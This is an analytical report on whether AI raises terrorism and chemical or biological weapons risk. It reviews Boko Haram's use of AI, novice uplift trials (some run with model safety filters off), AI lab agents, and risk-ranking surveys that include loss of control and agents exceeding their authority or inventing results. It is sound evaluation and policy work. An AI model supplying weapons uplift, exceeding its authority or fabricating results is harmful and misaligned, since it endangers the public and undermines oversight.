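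Sceptics have also been wrong before. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, a terrorism researcher whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admits that he and many others dismissed early concerns about drones. They imagined terrorists building large drones like the American military's, which the United States could easily shoot down. The Islamic State adapted small commercial ones instead. This example suggests that sceptics may be right that terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools but still underestimate what those tools can do.

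### What the evidence from Nigeria changes

Juelich found from interviews in Nigeria that Boko Haram had dedicated units for using AI. This contradicts some of what sceptics had written two months before she published. Glazzard and colleagues had described terrorists' use of AI as limited and mostly low-impact. They also cited Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who thought jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it.

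Poor internet access also turned out to be less of an obstacle than expected. Boko Haram operates around Lake Chad, one of the least connected parts of the world, but a few people with laptops could ask chatbots questions for the rest of the group. National figures for internet use are therefore a poor measure of what an organised group can do.

Broekaert and Clarke found that the Islamic State usually learns through its supporters, who experiment before the organisation gives its approval. But according to the interviews, the organisation itself supplied equipment and training in Nigeria. Researchers who watch supporters' online discussions, as Broekaert and Clarke did, could easily miss such direct support.

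The Nigerian evidence strengthens the claim that terrorists prefer familiar weapons. Boko Haram used AI to improve its existing kinds of attack, and Bergen notes that none of this work involved weapons of mass destruction. The interviews also do not establish whether AI makes attacks deadlier, which sceptics doubt.

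## Does AI help unskilled people make biological or chemical weapons?

Sceptics and people who rank mass-casualty weapons as the top AI risk agree that terrorists have mostly lacked the skill to make an effective biological or chemical weapon, but disagree about whether AI can supply that skill. In studies so far, novices with AI have done much better than novices without it at hard biology problems on a computer, but in a large laboratory trial in summer 2025 they were no more likely to finish the work.

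### Tacit knowledge

Written laboratory instructions leave a lot out. One step may be to wait until the cells look healthy, but a beginner doesn't know what healthy cells look like. Recognising them takes tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on in writing. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops most would-be attackers, a chatbot that explains the instructions perfectly will help them very little.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience there. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but rarely has. Some is muscle memory, and some belongs to a team rather than to any one member. They think it is more useful to ask how long each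 skill takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues believe the simplest biological misuse needs only the easier skills, and point out that about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms. But most of these students have teachers and working equipment, and they can ask for help openly, which someone planning an attack cannot do. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed even though the group had scientists, money and several years to work on them.

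Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that AI models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Their paper for RAND, an American research organisation, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argues that people can put into words most of what a technical project needs to succeed. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate.

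Nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory, though. Brent and McKelvey also knew enough to steer the conversation and recognise a good answer, and a novice may not. Their work is evidence of what information models can provide, but it doesn't show how much of that information an unskilled person could use.

### Four kinds of test

Knowledge tests are the cheapest way to study the danger. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts. This result appears in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the report's findings on biology. The score matters because the questions cover practical troubleshooting as well as textbook facts. But examiners write the questions in precise technical language, and a novice whose experiment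 has failed may not know what to ask.

In planning exercises, people write a plan for an attack but don't carry it out, and experts judge whether it would work. These exercises are more realistic because people have to get the help themselves.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and assess the results. They can follow up on a weak answer much as a determined attacker would, so they may find abilities that a fixed test misses. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger's warning that today's tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang adds that each test makes assumptions about the attacker, often without stating them. For example, a specialist's success doesn't reliably show what a teenager could do.

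The most realistic tests are uplift studies in which novices do harmless laboratory work. Researchers randomly assign some novices to use AI and the rest to a control group with only the ordinary internet, so the two groups are likely to start out about equally able.

In the largest such trial described here, 69% of the AI group learned to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the control group. Experts had expected novices to find this task difficult.

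Keeping a control group from using AI is difficult. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting these tests, warn that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use chatbots at home or share tips. If the control group uses AI, the measured uplift will be too small. Motivation also affects the results, because volunteers with little reason to persist may give up where an attacker would not.

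### Planning exercises since 2024

RAND ran one of the first controlled studies, published in January 2024. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

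OpenAI published a larger study soon afterwards, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant once OpenAI allowed for the number of comparisons it had made. The experts used a special version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may partly explain their larger gain.

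These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because later models have given stronger results. The older RAND study cannot rule out that today's models help unskilled people. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the trial cannot establish the size of the effect with much precision.

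In 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, reported a far larger exercise with 527 participants who had little relevant training. Each played an assigned fictional attacker and planned a chemical, biological or radiological attack, or the smuggling of nuclear material. One group used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, another had only ordinary internet tools, and a third planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

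The researchers counted uplift as material only if AI improved the plans by at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. The improvement also had to be statistically significant.

| Type of weapon | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
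| Nuclear | No | 26% |

Uplift was smallest in biology, the field that worries Amodei most. A better plan for a radiological weapon does not provide the radioactive material, so the radiological result is less frightening than it looks. Amazon says it changed the model before wider release and that the new version stayed below the company's thresholds.

Amazon was testing its own product, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the exercise, although marking the plans blind makes deliberate bias harder. The strict definition of uplift protects against false alarms, but it could hide a real improvement that appears only when people start from scratch. Participants had six hours to plan, while a real attacker could take months.

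### Novices in the laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, tried the more realistic approach on a small scale. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

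| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Succeeded within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The gap in the first row looks large, but ten people are too few to tell whether AI caused it. If AI had no effect and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. For the second row, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI half the time.

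Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers' laboratory observations are more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but some users found its answers so long that they slowed their work.

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they made was harmless.

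The participants received training only in laboratory safety and how to use AI. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
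|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The researchers had chosen the first row in advance as their main result, and it reflects four people succeeding in one group and five in the other. The difference in growing cells just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met that standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. AI users also got further overall, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

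Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial also had less statistical power than its size suggests. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

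An AI industry body helped fund the work, which could raise suspicions about a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many people read the Active Site result as support for the tacit knowledge barrier, and participants' own views partly fit that reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The AI group also came to think less of AI's help over the weeks, while the internet group increasingly thought AI would have helped them.

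But the AI models were often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the work by hand.

Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished the task, so practical skill appeared to be the main problem. But the notebooks showed that many people had asked for several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong combination. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and the success rate among them was 41%.

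That figure may overstate how easy the practical work was, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Even so, at least half of the 60 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Rodriguez and colleagues report that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Part of the barrier that the trial appeared to measure was therefore a weakness in the AI, and companies have since reduced that weakness.

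### AI that does part of the work itself

A novice who cannot tell good advice from bad might do better by handing the task to an AI agent. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) examined whether eight agents could design pieces of DNA, work with a machine that makes them and write laboratory procedures. The agents' performance varied, but all eight produced biologically sensible designs at least some of the time.

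*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven agents on specialist software that normally requires expertise, such as programs for designing proteins. Many agents scored about 80% when asked which tool performed a given function, but they did worse when they had to work out which tool to use from a realistic scenario. They could operate two of the tools, but not reliably, and giving them more biological detail did not consistently help. Models from the leading closed developers often refused risky requests.

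SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found a similar pattern when it compared AI agents with biologists who had doctorates. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical steps in assembling viral DNA. Results were mixed on steps that needed more creativity, and the agents could not complete the whole process.

Specialist tools are also easy to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report* states that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. AI agents could help untrained people use software that experts have had for years.

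The physical work is harder to hand over to AI. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and control the equipment. Such a laboratory could replace some of the skill a user would otherwise need. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. A lone attacker is unlikely to own anything like it but might order work from a company that runs an automated laboratory, so such companies may have to check what customers order.

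### Why the results conflict

The clearest contradiction is between the Active Site trial and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based work. The study gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which gave the novices an advantage. The experts' time limit doesn't affect the fourfold gain over the control group.

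Both studies used models from about the same time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain why one found a large effect and the other almost none. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. A computer task is finished once the answer is correct, but in a laboratory people must still carry out the work, and one mistake can ruin several days of it.

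| Study | Participants | Work | AI models | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack planning | Summer 2023 | None detected |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 experts and students | Written biology tasks | GPT-4 | Slight, could be chance |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory | o1 | One more success, could be chance |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | Mid-2025 | None in completing the core tasks |
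| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | Mostly mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Attack planning | Unreleased Amazon model | Material only for radiological plans |

The age of the models still matters when comparing studies from different years. The two 2024 studies tested systems that would look very weak today, and even the models Active Site tested are more than a year behind those of late 2026.

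Users' skill with AI matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often beat novices who were using it, so the novices either failed to get its best answers or rejected them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, although doing so might have helped with problems such as unhealthy cells. The participants who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells.

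Results also depend on how researchers define success. The Active Site trial found no benefit from AI in the number of workflows completed, but a fairly consistent benefit in the number of steps completed. For a government worried about weapons, completing the workflow matters more, because an unfinished virus can't harm anyone. But an attacker could keep working beyond the trial's eight weeks, so progress on individual steps is still a warning sign.

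### What the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that AI gives complete novices a lot of help with written and computer-based tasks, but that mid-2025 models gave them at most modest help with laboratory work. Current models probably help more because they give better advice, but the trials described here did not measure how much more.

Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk set two thresholds for AI: enabling another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus, and helping to produce satisfactory attack plans. In the Active Site trial, of which Righetti was an author, the share of people who completed the core tasks was no higher with AI. A gain of about ten percentage points is within the statistical uncertainty, but the tasks were much easier than the work Righetti's estimate assumed, because participants had a working laboratory and all the materials and never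 had to join the steps into one project. In Amazon's exercise, technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological attack plans an average 7% chance of successfully releasing the agent. The models in these studies therefore seem to have fallen short of both thresholds.

Trained people may be the greater worry, but researchers have studied them much less. Someone with a biology degree can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and already has some of the manual skill that AI cannot provide. *Bio hazards* reports that the field still lacks good data on whether experts or novices gain more from AI. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is particularly concerned about people with some expertise.

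Governments also have trained staff. According to James Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is a weaker claim than saying the model would help, but companies also add safeguards against misuse by novices when they cannot rule out that a model would help them.

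The evidence on chemical weapons comes mostly from planning. Amazon's model often gave expert-level instruction, but the plans did not become technically better by the study's standard, possibly because participants could find similar information online. Those who revised a plan with AI improved some of its operational parts, which cover matters such as avoiding the police. The laboratory trials that Gupta and colleagues list were all in biology, so they don't directly show whether AI helps a novice do dangerous chemistry.

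Past plots suggest that causing mass casualties is much harder than carrying out an attack. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release a substance. The plotters released it in 214 of them (55%), but only 11 attacks caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 comparable biological plots, 23 reached the point of use and none caused that many. Many plotters can therefore carry out some kind of chemical attack without AI. It matters more whether AI could help turn a small attack into a mass-casualty one, which experts can judge only roughly from a written plan.

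### A trial that would settle more

A better trial would compare people working with and without current AI models, and would include both novices and people with some laboratory training. It would also include people who had practised with AI for weeks, since Active Site gave its participants only four hours of instruction. Active Site's researchers are especially interested in these "AI power users".

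Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend testing people on a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because uplift is invisible if most of the control group succeeds anyway. That works well if AI makes a huge difference, but if it only doubles a very low success rate, the trial needs many participants to detect the effect. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% reliability would take between 250 and 300 people in each group. If 20% of the control group could finish an easier task and AI raised that to 40%, about 70 people in each group would be enough.

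Researchers could get some of the benefits of both by dividing the work into stages and letting people attempt each stage even if they had failed the one before. They would then learn which stages AI helps with, as well as whether it helps at all. A separate group would have to complete the whole sequence from scratch, without being allowed to move past a failed stage, because that is closer to what an attacker faces.

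Researchers need to run a separate laboratory trial for chemistry, using a harmless product that is about as hard to make as a dangerous one. Even a good trial with harmless substitutes would leave some doubt, because dangerous organisms and chemicals may behave differently, and a person who could be infected or poisoned by a mistake may work more slowly or give up.

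## How to compare rare catastrophes with frequent smaller harms

Even with a perfect laboratory trial, governments would find it hard to compare rare catastrophes with frequent smaller harms. A biological attack might kill 100,000 people but will probably not happen this year, whereas ransomware disrupts hospitals every year and kills relatively few patients. Analysts usually rank such risks by estimating how often each kind of event will happen and how much harm it will do, then multiplying the two. They can still reach opposite rankings because they disagree about the probabilities and how to count losses other than deaths.

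### Expected harm

The Federation of American Scientists uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which helps people find ways to reduce a risk. Vaccination against polio, for example, made people much less vulnerable and gave the virus fewer chances to spread, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists. But the formula is hard to use for ranking risks because "threat" has no unit.

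Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a version that does have units:

Expected harm = Attempt rate × Success rate × Severity

The attempt rate is the number of attacks people try each year, the success rate is the share that work, and severity is the harm each successful attack does.

This example uses invented numbers and counts only the deaths that AI adds. Suppose AI adds one death to each of 40 conventional attacks a year. Suppose also that a biological attack would kill 100,000 people and that, without AI, the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 each year.

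| Risk | Expected deaths a year that AI adds |
|---|---|
| 40 conventional attacks, one more death in each | 40 |
| Biological attack, if AI raises the chance to 1 in 1,000 | 90 (from 10 to 100) |
| Biological attack, if AI raises the chance only to 2 in 10,000 | 10 (from 10 to 20) |

The biological attack ranks first in the second row and last in the third. The two risks are equal if AI raises the chance of a biological attack to 5 in 10,000, so the ranking depends on whether the true chance is above or below that figure. We can't tell from experience, because decades without such an attack would be normal at the chance in either row. The ranking also depends on the death toll. If the attack would kill 40,000 people instead of 100,000, even the larger increase in its chance adds only 36 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the conventional attacks add.

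If the chance of a biological attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, about 99 decades in 100 would pass without one. In each of those decades, conventional attacks would have killed more people, and anyone who had prioritized biological attacks would seem to have been wrong.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that because attackers adapt, the terms in both formulas depend on each other, though the formulas treat them as separate. Suppose hackers have a 10% chance of breaking into one electricity company and a 90% chance of breaking into another. If they choose a company at random, their chance of success is the average, 50%. If they use AI to find the weaker company, it rises to 90%, even though neither company's defences have changed. An analyst who uses the average would then underestimate the danger.

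### How Britain scores its national risks

Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, compares terrorism and cyberattacks with floods and pandemics. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, and panels of outside experts challenge it. The same standard applies to every risk so that planners do not compare the best case for one with the worst case for another, according to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

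Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. According to the UK government, they assess malicious risks over two years because these threats change quickly, and other risks over five years. They base the impact score on the most severe consequences across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment.

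Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), an Australian study of AI risks, borrowed this method. The table shows the British likelihood scale beside the harm bands, both as given in the study.

| Score | British scale: chance of the event | Australian study: deaths | Australian study: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Under A$20 million |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | A$20–200 million |
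| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | A$200 million–2 billion |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | A$2–20 billion |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Over A$20 billion |

The British scales are logarithmic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Each step up multiplies the chance or the number of deaths by about five. A risk that scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact therefore has roughly the same expected deaths as one that scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, so a single chart can show both a rare disaster and a common accident.

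The chart works less well at its edges, where the worst AI risks lie. An attack that kills 2,000 people and an epidemic that kills two million both score 5 for impact. In the invented example, AI makes a biological attack ten times as likely, but the chance over two years rises only from 0.02% to just under 0.2%, so the likelihood score stays at 1. The method also scores one event at a time, so forty attacks a year with one extra death each would all get low impact scores, although together they add 40 deaths.

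These faults are serious in a ranking of AI risks, but they matter less in the register, which is meant for planning. A hospital needs to know roughly what to prepare for, and it would prepare in much the same way whether the chance of an event was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

In the 2026 register, a pandemic has a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% likelihood. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary for business continuity planners, reports that large CBRN attacks were also rated catastrophic in the 2025 edition but less likely than a pandemic. Neither score isolates AI's contribution to the risk. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. The officials responsible for each sudden event must show how AI could make it worse, so AI's contribution is spread across dozens of entries. In answer to a parliamentary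 question, the government said that the science and technology department also keeps a register of AI risks alone.

### Putting a price on cyber losses and lost trust

Most cyberattacks cost money and kill nobody, so comparing them with bombings requires an exchange rate between money and lives. The Australian bands imply one. At the bottom of band 2, nine deaths count the same as a loss of A$20 million, or about A$2 million per death. At the bottom of band 5, roughly 1,000 deaths count the same as a loss of A$20 billion, or A$20 million per death. The rate rises because the financial thresholds increase tenfold from one band to the next, while the death thresholds increase only fivefold. Each dollar lost therefore counts for much less, relative to a death, in the higher bands.

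The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about £1.9 billion, or roughly A$4 billion, which puts it in band 4 on this scale, alongside an attack that kills between 201 and 1,000 people. Many people would find that comparison absurd, but counting the loss as nothing would also be wrong, because a loss of that size eliminates jobs and reduces tax revenue that might have paid for hospitals. Analysts can choose a different rate for equating financial losses with deaths, but they can't determine the right rate by measurement.

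The British method avoids some of this difficulty by scoring disruption to essential services separately from deaths and money, so a cyberattack can rank highly without a large death toll. In 2026 officials raised the failure of the water supply to the top impact score after finding that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought. However, somebody still has to decide how many days without water are as bad as a given number of deaths.

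Lost trust is even harder to compare. One approach is to count the deaths it leads to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year and would kill 100,000 people. Suppose also that AI-made disinformation would raise the toll by 2% by persuading people to ignore medical advice. That adds 2,000 deaths if the pandemic happens, or 40 expected deaths a year, the same number as from the conventional attacks.

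This calculation captures only part of what people fear losing. If citizens stop accepting election results, the damage is serious even if nobody dies. Hall argues that terrorists take decisions away from voters, and that harm doesn't depend on the number of victims. A government can score such harms, as Britain does with its new entry on interference in democracy, but the score reflects a political judgement about what the country values. Publishing the ranking twice, once with deaths alone and once with the other losses included, would be more honest because readers could see how much that judgement changes the ranking.

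### What experts say when asked to rank the risks

The Australian study asked 64 experts in AI, policy, security and law to estimate how likely each of five threats was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how bad that harm would be.

| Threat | Experts who thought such harm likely | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses if it happened | Experts who thought government measures inadequate |
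|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that make errors or invent results | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Easier access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control over an AI system | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The ranking of risks depends on whether they are compared by likelihood or severity. Unreliable agents ranked first for likelihood. Loss of control ranked first for the most extreme outcome, with 54% of the experts expecting more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses if it happened. The overall priority was access to dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The experts gave such access a 40–50% chance of causing at least moderate harm, and put the likely toll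 at 201 to 1,000 deaths or the financial equivalent.

That first place could easily change. A 45% chance of 201 to 1,000 deaths means about 90 to 450 expected deaths. The experts put the chance of losing control of an AI system at 10–20%. At the midpoint of 15%, "over 1,000 deaths" means at least 150 expected deaths, with no upper limit. If the experts had 10,000 deaths in mind, loss of control would rank first, with 1,500 expected deaths.

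The Strategist also reports that, benchmarked against the British register, all five threats exceeded traditional dangers such as terrorist attacks on public transport. The comparison is partly unfair for deliberate misuse, because the Australian experts looked five years ahead and the British register looks only two years ahead for malicious risks. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 45% chance over five years is about 21% over two, which lowers the likelihood score from 5 to 4.

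The experts came from places such as universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Good Ancestors, the charity that ran the study, campaigns for an Australian AI law and a national AI safety institute. With 64 participants, a difference of a few percentage points between two threats means very little. Most participants thought current measures were inadequate, and that majority is too large to be due to chance, though it may reflect who agreed to take part.

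*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger American survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. It was carried out between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. Asked for the three greatest threats from AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Disinformation came next at 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI, both at 39%.

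These percentages measure how many people share a concern, and many people may share a fairly minor one. Someone who thinks biological weapons are 100 times worse than disinformation ranks the two in the same order as someone who thinks they are slightly worse. Only 15% of the respondents with government experience listed CBRN weapons among their areas of expertise, and 16% listed cybersecurity, so most were judging dangers outside their field.

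Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts, sending 350 invitations and paying each respondent $150. They warn that the sample probably contains too many people who were already interested in AI risk. Everyone saw the possible answers in the same order, which may have favoured answers near the top. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and also funded the Federation of American Scientists' work on converging risks. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

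The largest attempt, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from industry, universities, government and community groups. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years and expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

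All three surveys combine biological weapons and cyberattacks in one category, so they cannot settle the dispute between Amodei, who puts biology well ahead, and those who put cyberattacks first. A respondent worried only about ransomware would have chosen the same answer as one worried only about plague. The Australian study also had no separate category for AI-assisted conventional attacks. A future survey could easily fix this by listing each danger separately and asking respondents to estimate its probability and death toll.

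### Small wars and catastrophic terrorism

Kempkey and colleagues broke terrorism down further in August 2026. They asked whether more civil wars, insurgencies and other conflicts that aren't direct wars between great powers would increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI improves. They considered three ways this could happen and judged the effect on each part of their formula.

| Route | More attempts? | More successes? | More severe attacks? |
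|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters acquire skills and technology in war zones | Unlikely | Likely soon, highly likely as AI advances | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps separate groups work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

These words come from the scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "realistic possibility" means roughly 40–50% and "likely" 55–75%. The first route concerns tacit knowledge. A group can download an AI model anywhere, but it learns to use a weapon against real defences by fighting. Kempkey and colleagues cite Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. So far, the groups they describe have passed on human skill, and AI has played little part.

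This analysis includes a risk that the surveys miss. AI could increase terrorism by making small wars longer or more common, even if no terrorist uses a chatbot. The Global Terrorism Index finds that about 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries already in conflict.

The table cannot be turned into a number of deaths. Kempkey and colleagues caution that they judged the direction of each change, not its size, so a "highly likely" increase in the success rate could mean a rise from 10% to 11% or from 10% to 50%. Their judgements also depend on armed groups obtaining sufficiently capable AI. The three researchers worked from published studies and past cases, and no outside panel scored the terms independently.

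### Probabilities nobody knows

Critics of all these methods object that the probabilities are guesses. Multiplying a guess by a death toll gives a number that looks precise but is no more reliable than the guess. In the American survey, the middle half of the answers on the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years ran from 15% to 75%. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help was proportionally wider, from 0.15% to 13%.

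A rough estimate can still be useful if an analyst works out the probability at which the ranking would change. In the invented example, that was a yearly chance of 5 in 10,000. If every plausible estimate is above that threshold, the ranking holds even though the exact chance is unknown. If the estimates fall on both sides, nobody knows which risk is larger, and research that could narrow the range, such as better laboratory trials of AI uplift, becomes valuable.

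Some scenarios may be missing altogether. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Insurers often model the total loss over a period as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the sizes of the losses do not depend on how many events occur, the expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. An insurer can estimate both from past records for car accidents. For AI catastrophes there are almost no records.

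Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the people who write disaster scenarios to work separately from the underwriters who price them. Separation helps because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it too believable. Pricing can reduce alarm as well as increase it. If a disaster requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the disaster has about a 3% chance. But the underwriters would still have little data, and they couldn't price a scenario that nobody had thought of.

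The choice of experts also affects the guesses. If a fifth of the people in a field are very alarmed about AI and are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey, they will make up a third of the answers. This raises the estimates for every risk, and it changes the order if the alarmed group worries mostly about one of them. Excluding these people would lose expertise, since many of them became alarmed because they know the subject well. Righetti took a better approach by having both subject experts and people with strong forecasting records check his estimate. Organisers could also draw names at random from a list of specialists and report how the people who declined differed from those who took part.

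### Risks that feed one another

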